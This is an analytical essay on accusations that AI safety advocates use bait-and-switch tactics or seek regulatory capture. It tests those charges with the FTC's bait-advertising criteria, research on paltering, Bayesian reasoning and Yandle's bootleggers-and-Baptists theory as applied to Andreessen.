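# Charges of bait-and-switch and opportunism against AI safety advocates

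## What the critics allege and how such a charge can be tested

An AI safety advocate is a person or group that presses for rules or restraint because advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The most severe possibility is that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, which is called extinction risk (many writers call it existential risk, or x-risk). Advocates often also speak about present harms, which are harms that people already attribute to AI, such as lost jobs, injury to children, deepfakes and the local effects of data centres. Since 2023 a number of investors, computer scientists, journalists and officials have questioned these advocates' motives. These critics allege that the stated reasons for regulating AI keep changing because they were never the real reasons. They say the real aim is market power for a few companies, influence that somebody has paid for, or an end to AI development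 altogether.

The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months and accused frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the response drew 142 million views on the social network X alone. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lab staff, US lawmakers and the EU called for limits that week, while President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research group Google Brain, later told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". According to *Andrew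 Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he added that the industry stokes such fears for publicity and to shape regulation.

### Four kinds of speaker

A critic who writes about "the AI safety crowd" may mean companies, campaign groups, researchers or funders. These groups all worry about the dangers of AI but agree on little else.

Among AI companies, Anthropic has drawn much of the criticism. Before June 2026, it had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. That month, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power and for a government power to block releases, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. He named four dangers that rules should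 cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

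Campaign groups openly demand more. PauseAI US wants to pause the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all tasks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes protests and hunger strikes outside AI labs by people who regard every frontier developer as part of the problem. Other campaigners come from different backgrounds. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, became known in this field for opposing AI in surveillance and warfare.

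Researchers include academics and the companies' own staff. Their best-known joint act was a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put extinction risk beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but proposed no rules. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a paper on how people talk about AI, notes that some of the signatories may have meant only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, and that headlines then made extinction sound near. Many researchers do hold the stronger view. After Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, whose field is getting AI systems to do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%.

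Funders are the foundations and wealthy donors who pay for research, fellowships and campaigns. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which has long listed catastrophic risk from advanced AI among its reasons for giving. Outsiders learn what rules a funder wants mostly from the groups it pays. The categories can overlap. Anthropic is a funder as well as a petitioner, because Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's own proposals on testing and on lost jobs.

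The distinctions matter because critics often ignore them. Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in his newsletter, describes an "anti-AI coalition" of lobbyists, alarmist politicians, companies seeking favourable rules and individuals seeking attention. Yet Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, complained to Transformer that some in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" even though all of them are in the same race. His open wish for a pause is not evidence of what Anthropic wants, nor would a document proving that Anthropic wants to hobble its rivals be evidence about him.

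### Six charges

The accusations come in six main forms.

- Companies support regulation because they expect to profit from rules that weigh more heavily on their competitors.
- Companies call for regulation in public and then reverse themselves when a legislature produces some.
- Warnings of catastrophe are marketing for a product that sounds powerful, or a distraction from present harms.
- Advocates found that extinction did not persuade the public, and swapped it for jobs, children and other arguments that did.
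- Advocates seize on crises, such as a security breach or a resignation, to push a programme they already had.
- Donors have bought the influence that advocates enjoy in universities, newsrooms and government.

The charge about profit is the oldest of the current round. The investor Marc Andreessen made it in 2023, using an economist's theory about bootleggers and Baptists. Ng made it too that December, according to Constantin, when he accused big firms at a Senate forum of stoking alarm so that regulation would "pull up the ladder" behind them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic by name in October 2025. These critics fear what economists call regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

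Other critics say the warnings draw attention away from other problems. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, writes that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss real risks to the economy and society. Morris similarly argues that talk of doom can crowd out questions about health, relationships and schooling.

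These charges do not combine into one. A company that exaggerates its product's power in order to sell more of it cannot also be working to abolish it. A critic who makes both accusations is accusing two different groups, and has to say which evidence applies to each.

### What a bait-and-switch is

The term "bait-and-switch" comes from retail. A shop advertises a cheap television, but when a customer arrives, the salesman criticizes it or says it is out of stock, then sells the customer a more expensive one. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides on bait advertising, *16 CFR Part 238*, define the bait as "an alluring but insincere offer" to sell something the advertiser does not intend or want to sell. Its purpose is to move the buyer to something else, usually on terms better for the seller.

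A bait-and-switch requires a seller who does not want to sell what was advertised. A shop that advertises a cheap television and is content to sell it is not guilty of one, even if it would prefer to sell an expensive model. The political version likewise requires an advocate who does not want the policy they are proposing. Suppose a group campaigns for child-safety rules on chatbots and hopes to see all AI development stopped later. The charge fits if the group does not really want the child-safety rules enacted. If it wants both, its proposal is sincere, although it may have been less than candid about its further ambition.

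Nobody can observe an advertiser's intent directly, so the Commission lists conduct that counts as evidence of bad faith. A seller may refuse to show the advertised goods or take orders for them, disparage them, stock too few to meet foreseeable demand, demonstrate a defective one, or pay sales staff in a way that discourages them from selling the goods. Most of these have political counterparts. To test the charge against a group, one can check whether it rejects a bill that delivers exactly what it advertised, whether it starts calling the bill fatally flawed once passage looks likely, and whether it commits money and staff to the advertised cause or only lends its name.

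Under the same guides, a seller can be at fault even after selling some of the advertised goods, because a few real sales can lend the scheme an "aura of legitimacy". By the same reasoning, an advocate's support for one modest law does not prove good faith. A seller who secured the first contact by deception is also at fault, even if the customer learned the truth before paying. The Commission adds that bait advertising mainly aims to collect leads, the names of people who might buy. Campaigns also collect names, through petitions and mailing lists, and organisers may later count a person who signed up over deepfakes as a supporter of a pause.

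The comparison is limited, though, because legislators vote on a text. A statute on chatbots and children cannot become a ban on training large models unless it was drafted loosely or a legislature votes again. An accuser should therefore be able to point to where the switch occurs, such as a vague definition, a grant of discretion to an agency, or a list of supporters used for a new purpose.

### Conduct that resembles a switch

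Much of what critics cite is the more ordinary case of people having several reasons for one policy. Amodei listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption in a single sentence of the September essay, and believing in one of these doesn't make the others a pretence. De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people who worry about AI for various reasons, as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions. Such a coalition advertises one policy that its members support for different reasons, which is roughly the reverse of a bait-and-switch.

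Choosing which reason to stress is harder to judge. Every persuader does it, and some advocates now run message tests, the surveys and experiments that measure which arguments move people. Whether the choice is honest depends on whether the speaker believes the reason and thinks it deserves the weight the listener will give it. An advocate who believes that AI threatens both jobs and human survival may honestly talk to a trade union about jobs. One who thinks data centres use a trivial amount of water, but campaigns on water because it polls well, is insincere about the argument even if they sincerely support the policy. This is a different fault from bait-and-switch. Some advocates have resisted the temptation to do this. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that water use is one topic on which the two camps disagree, and warned against an alliance with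 broader anti-AI groups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's move from transparency to compulsory testing by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He says the danger has since arrived, as shown by the skill of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at finding security flaws. An outsider can test this kind of explanation by checking whether the event is real, whether it came before the new position, and whether it is relevant to it. Amodei's account, given in 2026, is retrospective and self-interested, so what Anthropic wrote in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence.

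### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is the hardest case to tell from honest emphasis. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses a false statement, and from lying by omission, which only leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected. For example, a car has been to the mechanic twice for failing to start. When asked whether it has ever had problems, the palterer truthfully replies that it drives smoothly and started last week in the bitter cold.

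In one of their experiments, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer, and each student asked what the buyer planned to do with it. Some buyers admitted to commercial plans, some claimed residential ones, and some paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property. Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. The difference between the last two figures is too small to be reliable. After the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, the sellers rated the honest buyer's honesty at about 6 on a seven-point scale, the palterer's at 3 and the liar's at 2.3.

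So paltering deceives about as well as lying and, once exposed, harms the deceiver about as much. But people find paltering much easier to do. When 550 online participants imagined selling the troublesome car, 71% of those offered a palter chose it over the truth, while only 55% of those offered an outright lie chose to lie, even though the lie came with better odds of a sale. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues linked buyers and sellers by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5 out of 7, but their sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning the facts. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

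Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, after accusations of data fraud, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. Gino is suing the university, and Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, gave December 2026 as the date for any trial. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled which data, three of Gino's four co-authors state that she helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives. The fourth said he did not know. In that survey, 52% of the executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and Gino's reported role is a reason to treat this figure with caution. The experiments with the land and the car rest on other people's data.

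These studies examined haggling, much of it hypothetical and between strangers paid a few cents, so they don't show how often lobbyists palter. But the dispute over AI has a similar gap between the two sides' judgements. The advocate remembers that every sentence about deepfakes was true, while the listener remembers being misled about what the advocate wanted. The researchers also found that people judge their own palters more harshly when the palter answers a direct question. If a senator asks, "Do you want to stop AI development?" and a witness who does want to stop it says only that children deserve protection, that reply is far worse than the same words in an opening statement.

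### Four tests

Four questions separate the stronger accusations from the weaker ones. Did the same person make both of the statements being compared? Was the alleged hidden aim already public? Would a sincere speaker have acted the same way? Do the details of the request benefit the speaker?

In Ng's account of swapped arguments, "doomsayers" pushed extinction a couple of years earlier, that failed, and a flood of messages about warfare and the environment is now on its way. This account describes a coalition, whose average message can change without any member changing theirs. If illustrators and parents join a debate that computer scientists began, talk of copyright and children will rise even though nobody has swapped arguments. To prove the charge, a critic has to name an organisation that argued one way and now argues another, or show that separate speakers work from a common script.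 Ng took the September warnings for a campaign, but Constantin writes that reporters at her own outlet, The Next Web, found imitation rather than coordination.

Published records often show whether an advocate hid an aim. PauseAI, for example, states its aim in its name. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with other worried people, years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to serve Anthropic. It leaves open whether the company now shapes its proposals to suit itself, since people with a sincere fear can also propose rules that benefit them. A published aim may also be unknown to the people whose support an advocate wants. A voter who is asked for a signature is not informed by a PDF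 that a few hundred enthusiasts have read, so the better question is whether the advocate told that voter about the aim.

One test of the charge is whether a sincere speaker would have acted differently, and much of the evidence fails it. Axios observes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". A cynic would behave like that, but so would somebody who believes, as Amodei professes to, that a careful company's abstention would only leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity, because people running a marketing scheme seldom give up their own money for it. Alexander writes that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million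 in equity.

Ng proposes testing whether an opponent holds a "consistent and persuasive" position or promotes whatever concern will sway the public at that moment. The test is sensible, and Ng, whose own view has hardly changed since 2023, passes it. But an advocate can do both, holding one position for ten years while choosing whichever argument for it will sway the public at the time. A sincere person can also change position after learning something new.

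Whether a proposal benefits its proposer is best judged clause by clause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order suits the leader. Amodei's June proposal looks more mixed. Its computing-power threshold spares small firms but covers Anthropic, while its requirement to pass outside tests is easiest to meet for a company that already runs many of its own. The details that matter are who falls under the rule, who writes the standard, who can afford to comply, and what happens to models that anyone may download free, which Ng believes the big companies want to block. Benefit alone is weak evidence of opportunism, since a careful firm would gain from almost any rule that punishes carelessness. Benefit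 becomes suspicious when the proposal contains a feature that helps the proposer and does nothing for safety.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why only some of these facts should change an observer's estimate. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain advocate has a hidden aim, and the advocate then changes arguments. The observer believes that 90% of advocates with a hidden aim would do this, but that 70% of sincere ones would too, because the news changes and audiences differ. Among 1,000 such advocates, 180 of the 200 with a hidden aim would change arguments, as would 560 of the 800 sincere ones. Those 180 are about 24% of the 740 who change, so the change should raise the observer's estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 24%.

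In another case, the observer again starts from a 20% chance of a hidden aim, but a document comes to light in which the advocate arranges to conceal an aim from the public. The observer expects such a document to surface for 50% of schemers and for 5% of sincere advocates, whose emails can also look bad out of context. Among 1,000 advocates, 100 of the 200 schemers and 40 of the 800 others would have one, so the chance of a hidden aim is 100 out of 140, or about 71%.

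The new odds are the starting odds (1 to 4) multiplied by the ratio between the two expectations. That ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3, for the change of argument and 50 to 5, or 10, for the document. Several pieces of weak evidence add less than they seem to. Three changes of argument would raise the observer's estimate only to about 35%, even if each were independent of the others. In practice they are rarely independent, because one shift in the news can cause all three.

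The same arithmetic explains why the quarrel goes on so long. Here are a friend of the advocates, the observer and a hardened critic, with the same invented expectations:

| Starting chance of a hidden aim | After a change of argument | After a document showing concealment | After a thorough search that finds no such document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 24% | 71% | 12% |
| 60% | 66% | 94% | 44% |

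After years of pointing at changed arguments, the friend and the critic would still disagree about as much as they did at the start, each convinced that the record supports them. People tend to forget the last column. If concealment usually leaves traces, then failing to find any is evidence of sincerity, and an accuser who has looked hard without finding them should be less sure than before.

### A bad motive and a true claim

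Even if a critic proves that an advocate is a schemer, it does not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Ball may be right that the industry imposed the extinction story, but the story could still be true.

Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) separates the question of whether to trust "the AI bros" from whether AI is dangerous. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that people cannot really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that they should believe the technology is dangerous and demand strict regulation. Ng, who takes the other side, unintentionally gives an example of the same distinction. His letter argues that oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, which led to millions of early deaths from dirtier fuels. Even if that history is right,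 the oil companies' motive does not show that the fear was overblown; a comparison of deaths from nuclear power with deaths from coal and oil would. People on both sides of the AI debate also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with two of the field's best-known worriers, is not worried himself and runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander remarks, but his interest in the company does not make him wrong either.

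A speaker's motive matters again when the listener cannot check the claim. Outsiders cannot check much of what frontier developers say because, as Axios notes, developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance. A developer's statement is evidence only if the developer would have said something different had the facts been different. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of the danger. The listener should then rely on the other evidence, without treating the company's bias as evidence that the models are safe.

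Some of the other evidence comes from people with less to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. A survey of opinion cannot settle whether the danger is real, but a company's wish to sell its product does not explain the answers. Giving outside evaluators free access to a laboratory, as Amodei proposed in November, would do more than a survey, because other people could then verify some of the companies' testimony and the companies' motives would matter less.

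Chief executives who are sincere about AI risk are still a poor choice to police the industry, because they have companies to run. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to the industry policing itself.

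## The bootleggers-and-Baptists argument

Marc Andreessen's version of the profit charge borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle wanted to explain why governments so often choose expensive ways of doing good. He argued that a regulation tends to succeed when one group wants it for moral reasons and another wants it for money. Good examples support the theory, but an accuser who relies on it has to show more than Andreessen did.

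### Sunday closing laws

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls that as an academic he thought regulators made costly mistakes because nobody had taught them economics. In 1976 he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules that other agencies proposed. He found that many of the regulators knew quite a lot of economics. More surprisingly, people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid he would get rid of them.

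He concluded that regulators were minimising their own costs rather than society's. A simple rule that applies to everyone is easier to enforce and gives an official fewer chances to make a mistake. An official also has to consider the industries and workers in a legislator's district. Industry and labour want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and a carefully designed regulation can provide that protection while the public believes its only goal is the public interest.

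The theory is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for a day. Yandle writes that both groups gain, and that regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The two groups don't need to meet, and the Baptists are sincere.

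Yandle restated the theory in 1999 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Baptists supply the moral argument that makes political action respectable, while bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. Yandle added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule and not its principle, which matters a great deal for testing the charge. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, as a Baptist might, but not a ban on drinking it, which a Baptist might also back but which would lose them customers.

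Yandle lists several clues to the bootleggers' influence in a rule's provisions: a requirement to use a particular technology instead of achieving a result, stricter terms for new plants than for existing ones, special review procedures for newcomers, and grandfather clauses, which exempt those already operating.

### The scrubber rule of 1977

His best illustration is the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. They required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Plants could have cut their pollution without scrubbers by burning coal from the western United States, which contains little sulphur, and a limit on emissions per unit of power would have let owners choose that option. Since owners had to buy scrubbers anyway, they had much less reason to buy cleaner coal.

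Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers had no reason to, and Yandle adds that in some cases people who wanted clean air didn't either. Because the requirement applied only to new plants, it also gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty ones running.

The bootleggers here were one group of the power companies' suppliers, who benefited while the regulated companies themselves had to buy the scrubbers. Applying the theory only to AI developers may therefore miss others with money at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, lists other established groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities, the healthcare industry and financial services.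 A profession that expects to lose work to AI has as good a reason to want strict rules as a developer that expects to lose customers to a start-up.

### When a firm gains from a rule

A firm that cares only about profit will back a rule when its gain from its rivals' higher costs exceeds its own cost of complying. Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl comes close to showing both the cost and the gain. In the early 1990s, protecting the owl led the timber company Weyerhaeuser to restrict logging on 320,000 acres. It also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and the price of lumber soared. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year earlier. The company employed biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland.

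Suppose, for example, that a law requires every AI developer to run a safety office costing $5 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $5 billion in revenue, but 25% for a firm with $20 million, which few businesses could survive.

Suppose also that there are 40 of these small firms and that ten of them, which had combined sales of $200 million a year, close. If the large firm picks up 15% of those sales, it gains $30 million in revenue, and if a fifth of that is profit, it earns an extra $6 million. After the $5 million it paid to comply, it is $1 million better off. If only five small firms had closed, the extra profit would have been $3 million and the law would have left the large firm $2 million worse off. A fixed cost hurts small firms more in both cases, but the large firm has a financial reason to lobby for the law only in the first.

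Changing one clause can reverse the result.

| Form of the rule | $5 billion firm pays | $20 million firm pays | Net effect on the large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million for everyone | 0.1% of revenue | 25% of revenue | Gains $1 million if ten small rivals close |
| $5 million, but firms under $100 million in revenue are exempt | 0.1% | Nothing | Loses $5 million |
| 0.1% of revenue for everyone | $5 million | $20,000 | Loses about $5 million |

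A large firm acting as a bootlegger would not ask for small firms to be exempt, because the exemption removes its advantage over them. Amodei's June proposal includes such an exemption through its threshold of computing power.

A law that exempts smaller firms can still protect a large firm from competition. A firm with $95 million in revenue that hopes to grow to $105 million would have to pay $5 million to comply, which is half of its extra sales and probably more than its extra profit. The threshold therefore protects the large firm from this rival just as the rival becomes a threat. The cost of complying also differs between firms of the same size. If the large firm already spends $4 million a year on a safety office voluntarily, the law costs it only $1 million more, and it needs to win far less business from its rivals to gain overall. This would be true of both a careful firm and a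 scheming one.

### Bootleggers who pay Baptists

The economist Jason Shogren gave the theory a mathematical form in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (1990). He models how much of its lobbying money a self-interested group should give to the moral campaigners on its side, and shows that the best amount is above zero unless certain conditions hold. The subsidy provides what he calls a "moral smoke screen", which makes self-interested lobbying extremely hard to tell apart from public-spirited lobbying. Existing estimates of the amount of self-interested lobbying may therefore be too low.

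Suppose a company stands to gain $100 million if a bill passes (the numbers here are invented, not Shogren's). Spending $1 million on its own lobbyists raises the chance of passage by two percentage points, which is worth $2 million to the company. Giving the same amount to a church group, which legislators trust more, helps the group spread the message it would have given anyway and raises the chance by five points, worth $5 million. The company should therefore fund the church group first and turn to its own lobbyists only when further gifts begin to achieve less.

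Researchers can sometimes trace who funds a campaign. Jeremy Horpedahl's *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* (2020) used compulsory disclosure reports from Arkansas, where counties vote on whether to legalise alcohol, and found real coalitions of churches and liquor stores. The stores were often in neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal, so they stood to lose customers if the county next door legalised it too. Most of the money came from the stores, though religious organisations sometimes contributed money and helped in other ways. This is about as good as evidence for the theory gets, because it includes named groups, a vote on a specific question, an obvious financial interest and a record of payments.

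### Andreessen's version

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm published his essay in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he could not let the demands for regulation continue unanswered.

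The argument starts with the claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) that every important new technology has set off a moral panic. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects old scares about inventions. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to fear. But he complains that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer think about it clearly. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asks whether anybody has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. His question is fair, because nobody can use a collection of false alarms to work out how often such warnings are wrong.

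Andreessen divides the people who demand AI rules into Baptists and bootleggers. His Baptists truly believe that AI threatens human existence: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from competition by start-ups and by open-source software, which anyone can download and modify for free.

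He illustrates this with national Prohibition in the 1920s instead of Sunday closing, which weakens the analogy. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, says that historians of the Mob generally date the birth of modern organised crime to Prohibition. If so, the criminals who profited most largely emerged because of the law and could have done little to get it passed. In Yandle's theory, bootleggers help bring about the rule they benefit from.

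Andreessen also differs from Yandle over who wins. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win", he writes, and the Baptists are left wondering where their reform went wrong. In Yandle's Sunday closing story the Baptists win too, since the bars do close. Yandle was skeptical of regulation, but he accepted the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that no interest group gets everything it wants, so regulators serve at least part of the public interest. A bootlegger's support for an AI law would thus be a reason to read the law closely, but it would not show that the law fails to reduce the danger.

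A month later, on a podcast that his firm sponsors, Andreessen was more specific about the motive. He said that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" in which every AI business needs fleets of lawyers, former officials on its staff and long compliance checklists, and that they want protection from open-source software as well as from start-ups. The point about open source has some force, because fixed compliance costs are hardest on developers who give their models away and may have no revenue to cover them. When Confino asked which big companies Andreessen meant, a spokesperson for the firm declined to give examples.

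Nobody could test the accusation without a specific company or legal clause to examine. Bootleggers can be identified by the detailed provisions they support, and American AI law had few of those in the summer of 2023. The suspicion was reasonable, because Altman had suggested licences for the most capable models and licensing is a well-known barrier to newcomers. But it was still a prediction about how companies would behave once legislators began drafting specific provisions.

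### The banking parallel

Andreessen's modern example of bootleggers winning is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", meaning that the government would have to rescue them because their collapse would do so much damage. According to Andreessen, Congress marketed the Act as doing this, but the big banks had co-opted it and are now "much, much larger".

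The growth is real, but it has several possible causes. JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia in 2008, two years before the Act. A weak law could have failed to shrink the banks even if they didn't write it. Compliance costs could also have hurt small banks more than large ones even if the large ones had fought the law. The theory fits only banks that lobbied for those costs, or for clauses that burdened their smaller rivals. Andreessen's essay names no clause that the big banks asked for. On the podcast he added that lawyers and lobbyists helped write much of the law, but companies also send lobbyists to weaken rules they oppose.

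A prominent provision of the Act, however, placed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision than smaller ones, which is roughly the opposite of a grandfather clause. A few such provisions would not rule out favours elsewhere in a very long statute, but they do make the size of the banks today poor evidence of what those banks wanted in 2010.

Confino finds the parallel only partly convincing. Many experts share Andreessen's low opinion of the Act, and the same giants still dominate Wall Street. But the banking trouble of early 2023 began among regional banks, not the institutions people had been worrying about. The example shows only that a reform can pass, carry the reformers' name and leave the largest firms dominant. To show that those firms arranged this outcome, a critic would need to know what they lobbied for in each clause.

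### Paid to worry

The essay's most sweeping accusation is that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers. "If you are paid a salary or receive grants to foster AI panic", Andreessen writes, "you are probably a Bootlegger." He says universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay people to attack AI.

This changes the meaning of "bootlegger", which Andreessen had just defined as somebody who profits when new rules shut out competitors. A university researcher who warns about AI has no competitors for a licensing law to shut out. Alarm may still bring her grants and attention, which is a good reason to check her work. But a Baptist minister also draws a salary, and that doesn't make him a bootlegger in Yandle's theory.

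Some of the links Andreessen supplied as evidence are also weak. The link for universities leads to a Stanford announcement of a report on the progress and risks of AI. Jacobs followed it and found that researchers already working at Stanford had started a project on the benefits and dangers of AI, and had found many benefits and some causes for concern. He calls Andreessen's description "a plain old lie". That is harsher than the evidence warrants, because Andreessen may simply have been careless, but a balanced report doesn't show that anyone was paid to spread panic. The link for think tanks leads to a Brookings Institution article arguing that the US government should regulate AI, a view many people hold without panicking.

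The criterion is also too broad. If being paid to hold a view about AI makes a person's testimony worthless, it disqualifies lobbyists paid to oppose regulation and, above all, investors in AI. Andreessen ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. He also sat on the board of Meta, a very large company with its own AI models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the analyst Ben Thompson said he was usually wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to talk up their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests must all be "pure as the driven snow". His point, that everybody has interests and a listener can still learn from them, was sound. It applies equally well to the researchers he had called probable bootleggers three weeks before.

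In the same interview he said that people who run companies or invest in them face consequences for what they say, and that he speaks when his views are also acceptable to the people who rely on him. He was describing how money can affect speech without anybody lying, and few salaried researchers have been as candid about their own constraints.

Financial interest does not even predict opinion very well. Within about a week of Andreessen's essay, an investor at another venture firm, Point Nine, published a rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. It agreed completely with his list of benefits and said that the firm was excited to invest in AI start-ups. The two investors disagreed despite having much the same financial interest. Financial interest also does little to explain the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer. Andreessen links to a report of Hinton's resignation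 from Google as an example of a true believer with terrifying warnings, but Hinton left that well-paid job before giving his warning, so he was hardly being paid to give it.

Shogren's result suggests that a better criterion would consider who pays the campaigner and whether the payer would profit from the rule. A charity funded by a wealthy donor with no stake in AI differs on this test from one funded by a company that expects the rule to ruin its competitors. The names and amounts involved in AI advocacy have to come from disclosure records, which Andreessen's rule of thumb cannot replace.

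### Judging the arguments on their merits

Andreessen says that identifying the actors and impugning their motives "isn't sufficient", and that people should consider both groups' arguments on their merits. He also accepts that the Baptists may be right, so he does not offer the theory as proof that AI is safe.

He does also address the merits, arguing that AI cannot decide to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code that people build and control, is not alive, and has no more goals than a toaster. He also complains that believers in extinction risk offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong.

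Then he returns to motives, which he says he would not normally do. He suggests that people who build AI and warn about it are boasting of their own importance, that professional safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk has become a cult. None of these ideas depends on Yandle's theory. Cult members usually believe what they profess, so the cult explanation treats believers as more sincere than critics of AI regulation who use the theory usually do. The suggestion about boasting is more interesting, because it explains why someone might sincerely overrate a danger without expecting any money from it.

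Jacobs accuses Andreessen in turn of running "a bait-and-switch con". Andreessen's essay first describes an AI tutor as infinitely patient and compassionate, then a few pages later describes AI as only code that wants nothing. The inconsistency is worth pointing out, although Andreessen could answer that software may behave patiently without feeling anything. It is not a bait-and-switch in the retail sense, because Andreessen advertises more AI with fewer restrictions, and that is what he wants.

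### "Safety" and "alignment"

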